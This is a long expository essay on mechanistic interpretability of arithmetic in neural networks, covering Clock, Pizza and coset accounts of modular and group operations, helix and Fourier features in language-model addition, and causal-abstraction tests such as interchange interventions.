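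This fit is stronger evidence than an R² above 0.99 for an error curve, because the integral requires a slope of 2, which leaves nothing to adjust, and because the fit is to the weights that carry out the calculation. Yip and colleagues noticed the relation before they had the integral to explain it, so it wasn't a prediction, but they found the same structure in another 150 networks. They also used the integral to prove limits on the neurons' error without running every pair of inputs. The limits were loose, but smaller than the quantity the neurons approximate. A badly wrong description of the neurons probably wouldn't give such a proof.

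Yip and colleagues also explained why the logits of supposed Pizza networks often look more like a Clock's. For each main frequency, these networks also use a secondary one that is twice as high. On a circle that goes round twice as fast, the numbers 1 and 7 of the 12-hour clock land on the same point instead of opposite points. Zhong and colleagues had already described a correction of this kind, which adds

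−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

to the logits and needs only the average of the two inputs. If the correction has half the weight of the main term, the combined factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair. The Clock formula then explains 98 per cent of the variance in the logits, although no part of the network multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb).

The 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported is therefore not enough by itself to rule out Pizzas with corrections. Their network's frequencies are better evidence against them. The five main frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and doubling them modulo 113 gives waves of frequency 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. None of these is among the main five, and the input vectors contained only one other frequency, so at most one of the five could have had such a correction.

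### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number modulo 12 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If a sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it is divisible by 4, it must be 0, 4 or 8. Only 8 is in both sets. Mathematicians call these evenly spaced sets cosets.

Numbers such as 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split up this way. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Each neuron is active when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset. Different frequencies give different sets, and the right answer stands out because it belongs to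 the active sets at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues proved that, under this account, a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the others. For sums modulo 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that every wrong answer will score at least a tenth lower than the right one. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew slowly with the modulus, and logarithmic curves fitted this growth closely.

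McCracken and colleagues also fitted the inputs of first-layer neurons with the simplest formula, a wave in a plus a wave in b. It fitted well in several kinds of network, and replacing the neurons with their fitted versions usually left accuracy unchanged. For sums modulo 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as the account suggests. The simplest networks, with one layer of neurons and no learned vectors for the numbers, use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or learned vectors reduces the number of frequencies so much.

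McCracken and colleagues present their account as a template that both the Clock and the Pizza follow, just as selection sort and bubble sort both fit the description "repeatedly swap cards that are out of order." Evidence that a network uses the Clock or the Pizza therefore can't count against the template, and evidence for the template doesn't show which of the two the network uses. In this respect, the template describes the same networks more abstractly, and the earlier findings about circles and frequencies still hold.

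One part of the new account conflicts with an older account. If a neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, the two inputs have not been multiplied before they reach the neurons. Zhong and colleagues had said that attention multiplies them in a Clock network.

### Whether trained networks use the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined this conflict in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They took all the neurons with the same frequency and plotted their combined input for every pair of numbers. In a Clock, pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle, while in a Pizza they should spread out inside the circle and form a disc. The Clock network produced a disc almost identical to the Pizza network's.

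Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in both networks. A circle and a disc both span two dimensions, so this figure can't distinguish between them, and the evidence against the Clock comes from the shape instead.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers, a and b, each neuron responded to most. Neurons usually responded most when a and b were close together, as the Pizza algorithm requires, in networks with ordinary attention and in those with fixed attention. They conclude that both designs use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

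The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that ordinary attention seems to produce something close to a Pizza with a little of the Clock added. Their theorem that rules out the Clock assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already excludes multiplication. The theorem therefore applies to real networks only to the extent that this formula fits them. In networks with ordinary attention, they found that some neurons also receive a term that depends on the sum, and they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. The two designs also differed strongly in gradient symmetricity, although neither this measure nor distance irrelevance classified every network correctly.

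This contradicts Zhong and colleagues' claim about attention more directly than it contradicts Nanda and colleagues, who never said that attention alone did the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines of a + b in the neurons' output, and these would be there if the neurons did most of the multiplication. The new comparison used sums modulo 59, so it doesn't settle what happened in the original network.

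Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found another arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side rather than averaged. The neurons' inputs then keep both circles, which together form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. Like Clocks, these networks have high distance irrelevance, but they don't multiply the inputs first.

That matters for the November 2026 results of Sager and colleagues, whose networks also receive the two numbers side by side. They varied the training method and found the same wave-based calculation each time, spread over very different numbers of neurons. In one comparison, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254, out of 256. They relied partly on distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990, to exclude the Pizza. These values rule out the Pizza's pattern in the logits, but the torus would also produce them, so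 they are not evidence that the networks use the Clock's second step.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still relies mainly on fitted waves. It examines networks that generate an image of the sum from images of the two numbers, and finds that the angle addition identities fit the internal activity well. The sum's sine and cosine are therefore probably present, but a Pizza algorithm with corrections could also produce them.

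### Multiplication and the choice of waves

A poor fit can mislead, just as a good one can. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime, but researchers who looked for waves in these networks found nearly every frequency instead of a few. This suggested that the networks multiply using a different algorithm that is harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had looked for the wrong waves.

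Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, because the powers from 3¹ to 3⁶ leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers modulo 7 corresponds to adding their discrete logarithms. For example, 2 and 6 are 3² and 3³ modulo 7, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 12 does.

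If the numbers go around the circle in order of their exponents instead of their usual order, the network's weights again contain only a few frequencies and the neurons fall into clear groups. The earlier analysis tested waves that suit addition, so their failure to fit was evidence only against an algorithm built from those waves.

### The dispute over combining shuffles

Modular addition and multiplication are both group operations, which combine two items into a third and can always be undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards also form a group. Doing one shuffle and then another has the same result as a single third shuffle, though the order usually matters.

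*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all such groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to every item so that multiplying two items' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, these can be the matrices that rotate a circle. Their entries are sines and cosines, and multiplying them applies the angle addition identities, so the Clock algorithm is a special case. Given inputs a and b, the network would look up their matrices, multiply them, and multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of each possible answer c. The score for c is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is highest when c is correct.

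Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one layer of neurons on the five-card shuffles. Formulas from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits. One representation records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. The input vectors had room for 120 dimensions but used only 17, the total number of entries in the two representations' matrices. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger matrix for the combined shuffle raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

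In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that compare positions, and they found matrix multiplication only for the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are just 1 and −1.

Suppose a neuron helps compute whether two shuffles together move the card in position 1 to position 5. Its first input is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five positions the first shuffle sends that card to. Its second input encodes which position the second shuffle sends to position 5, using the same numbers with the signs reversed. The two inputs cancel exactly when the positions are the same. The shuffles that send the card in position 1 to a given position form a coset, so the neuron's inputs depend only on cosets. Twenty-five such comparisons, one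 for each pair of starting and finishing positions, completely identify the combined shuffle.

The next table compares what the two accounts predict.

| Finding | Matrix multiplication | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Logits follow formulas from a few representations | Predicted | Predicted |
| Removing the parts that match those representations ruins performance | Predicted | Predicted |
| Reversing the sign of one input ruins performance, but reversing both does no harm | Predicted | Predicted |
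| A neuron's input is nearly constant within each coset | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss | Not predicted | Predicted |

The close fit to the logits couldn't show whether the network implemented the algorithm, because Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets two permutations share gives scores that correlate with the same traces. Their sign-reversal tests couldn't show this either, since two minus signs cancel in matrix multiplication.

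The results in the last two rows made the revision necessary. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of the five-card shuffles for the one whose cosets best described each neuron. A search over so many candidates will find some pattern by chance, but for most neurons the spread within cosets was less than a millionth of the total, which chance can't explain. The absolute value test replaced ReLU, which keeps only positive numbers. With ReLU, a neuron can miss half of the cases in which the positions differ, so the network needs a second neuron to catch the rest. The absolute value catches both halves at once, and with it the networks kept their perfect accuracy and their loss fell.

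The two accounts are closer than they seem in the dispute. The four-row matrices permute five particular vectors, one for each card, so a shuffle sends card 1 to position 3 exactly when its matrix sends the first vector to the third. A network that tracks cosets will show strong traces of this representation even if it never multiplies two of the matrices. McCracken and colleagues later proposed that networks use exact or approximate cosets for both modular addition and shuffles.

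### Comparing explanations by what they prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, compared the rival accounts by how much each helps to prove about a network's accuracy. The accuracy of a network trained on five-card shuffles can be proved by running all 14,400 pairs, without any explanation of how the network works. A good explanation should make a shorter proof than this possible.

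Their method starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, a program calculates how far the idealised network scores the right answer above the next best, and a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. The share of pairs for which this holds is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

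The explanation saves work by showing which cases must turn out alike. If a neuron is constant on a coset, the program has to check only one member. Wu and colleagues' own account, based on representations, implies that the idealised network's lead is the same for every pair. In one of their examples, a proof based on this account guaranteed 100 per cent accuracy, while a proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0 per cent. Their account gave a useful guarantee for most of the networks they trained.

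The coset account could be true even though it yields a guarantee of 0 per cent. A description can be correct for each neuron but leave out too much about how the neurons' contributions add up, and the proof then has to allow for the worst case. An explanation can therefore score poorly on this test because it is incomplete as well as because it is wrong. The test is also demanding in practice. The networks in these proofs have only one layer of neurons, and the researchers knew the right answer to every possible input.

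## Spiral and wave formulas fitted to addition in language models

The networks in the modular addition experiments learned only one operation. Pretrained language models learn from text, yet many can add two-digit numbers, and sines and cosines fit their internal activity too. Some researchers conclude that these models use trigonometry to add. Others have studied some of the same models and found a large collection of rules of thumb.

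### Waves in a finetuned GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, finetuned the 48-layer GPT-2 XL to add two numbers up to 260, after which it answered correctly 99.7 per cent of the time. They converted the output of each attention layer and feed-forward block into scores for the possible answers and split the scores into waves. A few waves with short periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, which they call Fourier features.

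For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 favours every even number, and one with period 10 favours 98, 108 and 118. A much longer wave favours numbers near 108. The sum of the waves peaks at 108. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by removing either all the long ones or all the short ones, dividing them at a period of about 10.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward blocks | From both |
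|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing long waves from the feed-forward blocks put the model's answers off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, while removing short waves from attention put them off by less than 6. The approximate size of the answer therefore seems to come from the feed-forward blocks, and its last digit seems to come mostly from attention.

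The last column is the least informative, because any set of scores with a sharp peak at one number contains both long and short waves. Removing either kind everywhere would damage the answer no matter how the model computed it. The difference between attention and the feed-forward blocks is more informative, because the method does not guarantee it.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 XL on addition alone. It had no such short waves and reached 94.4 per cent accuracy. The much smaller GPT-2 small reached only 54 per cent, but 100 per cent when it started with the number vectors of a pretrained model. Pretrained vectors clearly help, although they contain more than waves.

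The researchers could not inspect the internal states of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they had only the models' wrong answers, which were all off by multiples of 10. They suggest that Fourier features play a critical role in these models too. But a person who adds on paper and forgets to carry the one is also off by exactly 10, so the errors alone don't show that the models use Fourier features.

### The helix

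Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the vector that represents a number inside a model:

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each period T]

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix of fitted coefficients. With one period, the formula describes a helix, in which the point for a number goes round a circle and moves steadily along a line as the number grows. With four periods, there are four circles that share one line.

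This gives nine functions of a. Kantamneni and Tegmark first reduced each vector to 100 dimensions, so C has 900 coefficients per layer. They fitted these to 10,000 values, 100 for each number from 0 to 99. One of the nine functions, sin(2πa/2), has no effect because it is zero for every whole number.

They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of two-number sums correctly. To find out whether the models use the helix, they ran a model on a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced its state at the first number with the fitted helix for 36. They then measured how much this raised the logit for 95, the answer to 36 + 59. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the best layer for each replacement.

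| Replacement | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real state for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the states vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix restores 86 per cent of the effect of the real state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any arrangement. The helix also outperformed the nine directions of greatest variation on numbers left out of the fit.

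The polynomial is a weak comparison because a wave with period 10 has about 20 peaks and troughs between 0 and 99, and a polynomial of degree nine can have at most eight. The polynomial's poor result shows that the model uses something periodic, but many different codes are periodic. For example, a code that gave each last digit its own arbitrary symbol would also repeat every ten numbers. Any such code is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, and the helix includes three of these five. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe ordinary decimal digits as a generalised helix. The fit therefore can't distinguish a model that rotates circles from one that adds digits.

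The helix restored less of the answer than the nine directions of greatest variation did on three other tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

The same paper shows that a formula can fit with a high R² and still be too inaccurate to explain how well a model adds. A straight line fitted the number vectors in GPT-J with an R² of 0.997, but over the range from 0 to 99 that leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by moving along the fitted line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent.

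### Which steps of the Clock they tested

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a form of the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding their angles. To add 36 and 59, for example, start with the circle with period 10, where 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

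They divide the algorithm into four steps and trace them in GPT-J.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model represents a and b as helices | Patching in the fitted helix restores most of the answer |
| Attention heads copy both helices to the last position | Heads restricted to fitted helices keep almost 80% of the effect of the 20 main heads |
| Feed-forward blocks 14–18 turn them into a helix for a + b | Fits to the blocks' inputs and outputs, with patching; the operation itself not isolated |
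| Blocks 19–27 read the answer from that helix | Fits to their inputs, and patching that measures direct effects on the logits |

Kantamneni and Tegmark inferred the third step, the one that would make the procedure a Clock. Patching showed that a helix for a + b at the last position carries much of the answer. But if a model represents numbers as helices, its answer will be on a helix however it did the addition. They acknowledge that they don't know how the blocks create the helix for a + b, and offer the angle addition identities as a hypothesis.

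They fitted the input of each of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1 per cent of the total, with waves in a, b and a + b plus three linear terms, using 27 parameters per neuron. The fitted inputs gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones. In blocks 14 to 18, the waves were mainly in a and b separately. Neurons in a Pizza network also receive a sum of such waves, so this is not evidence that the blocks multiply the waves as the Clock requires.

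The case is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b restored less of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified algorithm because its neurons are gated, meaning that each one multiplies two signals computed from its input.

They also tested whether dropped carries explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 per cent were 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. If the model were dropping carries, the answers that were 10 too low should have come more often from sums whose last digits add up to more than 10, but they did not.

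### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. They found that about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer are enough to produce most of the correct answers, and plotted when each one is active. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range. No single neuron identifies the answer, but many of them each add a little to the right answer's logit. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

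Nikankin and colleagues listed such patterns and assigned a neuron to a pattern if the inputs that most strongly activated it overlapped with the pattern by more than 60 per cent. This classified 91 per cent of the main neurons. That figure depends partly on the length of the list, and they acknowledge choosing patterns that people can recognise.

Their causal evidence is stronger. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent. The drop was usually smaller on other sums. Removing the neurons whose patterns matched a particular sum did much more damage than removing the same number of other neurons.

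### Approximate and last-digit pathways

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a replacement for the feed-forward blocks, made of units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how these units affect one another. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits. It includes a unit that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and this unit makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two pathways produce the answer 95.

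The researchers then changed the units' activity in the real model. When they suppressed the units for "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway failed while the approximate one stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the second number's last digit twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. These results therefore support the separation of the pathways better than they support any exact account of what happens inside them.

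Ameisen and colleagues explain why a unit for each pair of digits might be necessary. A unit's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The replacement units have this limitation by design, but gated neurons don't, because they can multiply. The replacement units could therefore exaggerate how much the model itself relies on tables.

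### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron active for even sums follows a rule of thumb in one account and a wave with period 2 in the other. The removal experiments don't show which account is right either. If many neurons carried out a rotation together, each would contribute most at certain angles, so removing the neurons active for sums ending in 5 would still do the most harm to those sums.

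Some findings do not fit a purely trigonometric account. Ameisen and colleagues found important units for numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, and a few waves cannot describe these units. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism. A lookup table and a rotation could also fail differently, because a table can have a single wrong entry, such as the one for 6 + 9, while a rotation treats all pairs of last digits with the same sum alike.

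Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closest to observing the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark had to infer. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero lowered addition accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86 per cent. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on a circle.

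One neuron in the period-5 group multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The result is a product of two periodic functions, as in the angle addition identities, but it is equally one entry in an addition table for remainders after division by 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from each number in this way for questions about hours, days and months, but none do for plain sums.

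*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, published in April 2026, says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. The evidence so far fits several interacting mechanisms better than a single algorithm, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* interprets it the same way.

### Waves that come from the text

Periodic number vectors also appear in systems that can't add, which makes them weaker evidence for trigonometric addition. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues, including all four researchers from the 2024 study of GPT-2 XL, found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including simple word vectors and even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. People presumably write round numbers more often, which is enough to make the counts rise every ten numbers.

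They also tested whether a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from its vector. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| System, all with a peak at period 10 | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 |
| word2vec, a simple word-vector method | 29 |
| LSTM | About 0 |
| Transformer trained on text with its numbers replaced at random | About 0 |
| Counts of each number in the text | About 0 |

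The LSTM had a larger peak than the transformer. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for recovering the remainder but not sufficient, because numbers with the same last digit can differ so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlap. A peak alone is therefore almost no evidence of an algorithm.

Ordinary text can produce even the usable kind of periodicity. The transformer's score fell to 29 when the researchers swapped numbers between passages, breaking the link between a number and its surrounding words. The score was still 45 when each training sequence contained at most one number, so the model had no sums to learn from.

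Training on arithmetic can produce the same structure, depending on how the model divides numbers into tokens. When each token holds three digits, adding nine-digit numbers requires computing a sum modulo 1,000 for each token. Networks trained on this task developed periods of 2, 5 and 10, or 3, 5 and 15 when the numbers were in base 15. Networks trained on sums that fit in one token did not develop such periods consistently.

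The patching experiments still show that models use periodic states when they add. But these results remove most of the reason to infer the Clock algorithm from the shape of those states, since the states would probably have that shape whatever method a model used.

Language models place the twelve months on a circle, which can mislead readers about how the models calculate with months. The shape suggests that a model finds the month six months after August by going halfway round the circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that, in simple word-vector models, the circle arises because how often two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

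Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead combines the two inputs by ordinary addition. At the position where it works out the answer, the model combines them in layer 18, but the circle of months appears only in layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied part of the model's state from the months question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, which is 6 + 8, or sometimes 114. Copied states for totals of 3 and 15 made the model give different numbers, although both totals mean March and addition modulo 12 would have made them identical.

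## What interventions add to a fit, and what they leave open

Feucht and colleagues carried out an interchange intervention when they copied part of Llama's state from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In this kind of intervention, the researcher runs a network on one input, the base, but gives some component the activity it had on another input, the source. If the component implements an algorithm, the researcher can use that algorithm to predict the network's new output. Unlike an ablation, such as Balogh's removal of the four heads, an interchange supplies a specific value that is wrong for the base input, and the output shows how the rest of the network uses it.

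### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

The formal theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both the algorithm and the network as causal models, each with variables and a rule for computing every variable from others. The algorithm's variables might include a running total, and the network's variables are the activities of its neurons. A mapping assigns each variable of the algorithm to a group of neurons and specifies which activity stands for which value. The network implements the algorithm under that mapping if setting a variable in the algorithm and setting the matching neurons in the network always lead to matching results.

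In this theory, a behavioural match is the special case in which the algorithm has only an input and an output, with no intermediate variables to test. Abstraction also comes in degrees. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues simplify bubble sort into a set of equations that any sorted list satisfies, and selection sort would fit those equations equally well. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm must therefore say which of the algorithm's variables the claim covers.

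In the strictest version of the theory, the groups of neurons do not overlap. Networks often spread one quantity over many neurons that also carry others, so researchers usually rotate a layer's coordinates first and assign each variable to some of the new coordinates. A method called distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation until interchange interventions produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

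### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The network might first compute x + y, store the sum at some location L, and then add z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activity at L with the activity from a run on (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

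However, the output is also 12 if L holds y + z, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, or if it holds x + z, because 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. One pair of inputs can easily fail to separate the hypotheses, so the definition requires a match for every pair. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs. Some pairs are much more informative than others. For example, if the source is (2, 4, 7) instead, each hypothesis gives a different output.

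| What L holds | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| x | 2 + 2 + 3 | 7 |
| y | 1 + 4 + 3 | 8 |
| x + y | 2 + 4 + 3 | 9 |
| z | 1 + 2 + 7 | 10 |
| x + z | 2 + 2 + 7 | 11 |
| y + z | 1 + 4 + 7 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 2 + 4 + 7 | 13 |

Without the swap, networks of all these kinds output 6, and they also give the right sum for every other input, so no curve fitted to their outputs could distinguish them. The swap distinguishes them because it puts part of one problem next to part of another, a combination that no ordinary input produces.

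An output of 9 is also consistent with L holding x and y separately and the network adding them later, since copying both numbers has the same effect as copying their sum. To check whether the addition has happened yet, a researcher can look for a part of L where an intervention changes x but not y. If there is one, the numbers are still separate.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this kind of experiment on a GPT-2 small that they had finetuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. At each layer, they searched for 256 directions that carried a given quantity. Up to layer 4 they could change each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could change only the complete sum. The hypothesis that the directions held the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, even where the numbers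 were still separate, because directions that carry all three numbers also pass the test for the sum.

Between those layers, the best hypotheses were that the network held x + y or held z by itself, and both were only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, so they assign each input to the algorithm that describes it best. This improves accuracy, but one of the available algorithms has no intermediate steps, so assigning every input to it would give a perfect score without explaining anything.

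The same problem would affect an interchange test of L1H11, the attention head that still matched Balogh's Bloom filter formula. The researcher would first have to say which internal state is the bit array. If the head is a Bloom filter, moving that state from one prefix to another should make the head treat the first prefix's words as already seen and produce the first prefix's false positives. But the head has a separate key for each token, so there is no obvious place for a shared array. Treating all the keys together as the array would not help, because swapping them all is practically the same as swapping the prefix, and any head that matches tokens by their keys would pass.

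Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tried the method on two networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. An algorithm had computed the correct label for each pair of sentences, working up from words to phrases to whole sentences. A network based on the language model BERT classified 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, and some of its internal states behaved like the algorithm's intermediate results. An LSTM classified 46 per cent correctly and showed no such structure.

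### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation is non-identifiable if the available data cannot single it out. To see how often this happens, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". There are 56 ways to compute it with up to three levels of logic gates.

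They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. Then they listed every way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. One neuron can have several readings. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has an activity of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any activity above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

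Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like their variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This result matters more than the larger count of readings because these mappings passed the test that is supposed to show which algorithm a network implements.

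In a wider set of experiments, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such mapping. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

These counts overstate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ only by an idle neuron count as two explanations, and so do two copies of the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, which allow 16 pairs of base and source. A task with more inputs and more intermediate results gives a wrong algorithm many more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different but say that somebody has to demonstrate it. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished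 handwritten zeros from ones, though they did not run the interchange test there.

### When the mapping does the work

A mapping, like a curve with free parameters, can be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a mapping may transform each layer in any reversible way, it can match practically any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof covers interventions that copy states from other inputs, the kind researchers normally use.

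The proof's most important assumption is that no layer loses information, so each internal state identifies the input that produced it. The other four are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task. A complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from the state, run the algorithm itself, and select a state that makes the network output the result, with the network supplying only a code for the inputs.

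Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings on the task in which a language model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They used small neural networks as the mappings and tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Models with random weights, which cannot do the task, matched the algorithm perfectly.

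The theorem shows only that a mapping exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The experiments partly address this, because Sutter and colleagues scored the mappings on examples they had not used for training. But in a simpler task, an algorithm that copies its first input stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. They attribute this to the mappings still being too small.

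The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. During any period a rock passes through a series of different physical states, and someone can label these with the automaton's states in the order the automaton would visit them.

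David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these labels cover only what actually happened. He argued that an object implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states and with other inputs. He added that if the automaton's state has several parts, each should correspond to a separate part of the object.

Interchange interventions test the requirement about what would have happened. The mappings that Sutter and colleagues constructed are trivial but satisfy this requirement, at least for states that some input can produce. They don't satisfy the requirement about separate parts, because each mapping re-encodes a whole layer and separates the variables only in the new code. Non-overlapping groups of neurons would satisfy that requirement, and allowing a rotation relaxes it only slightly.

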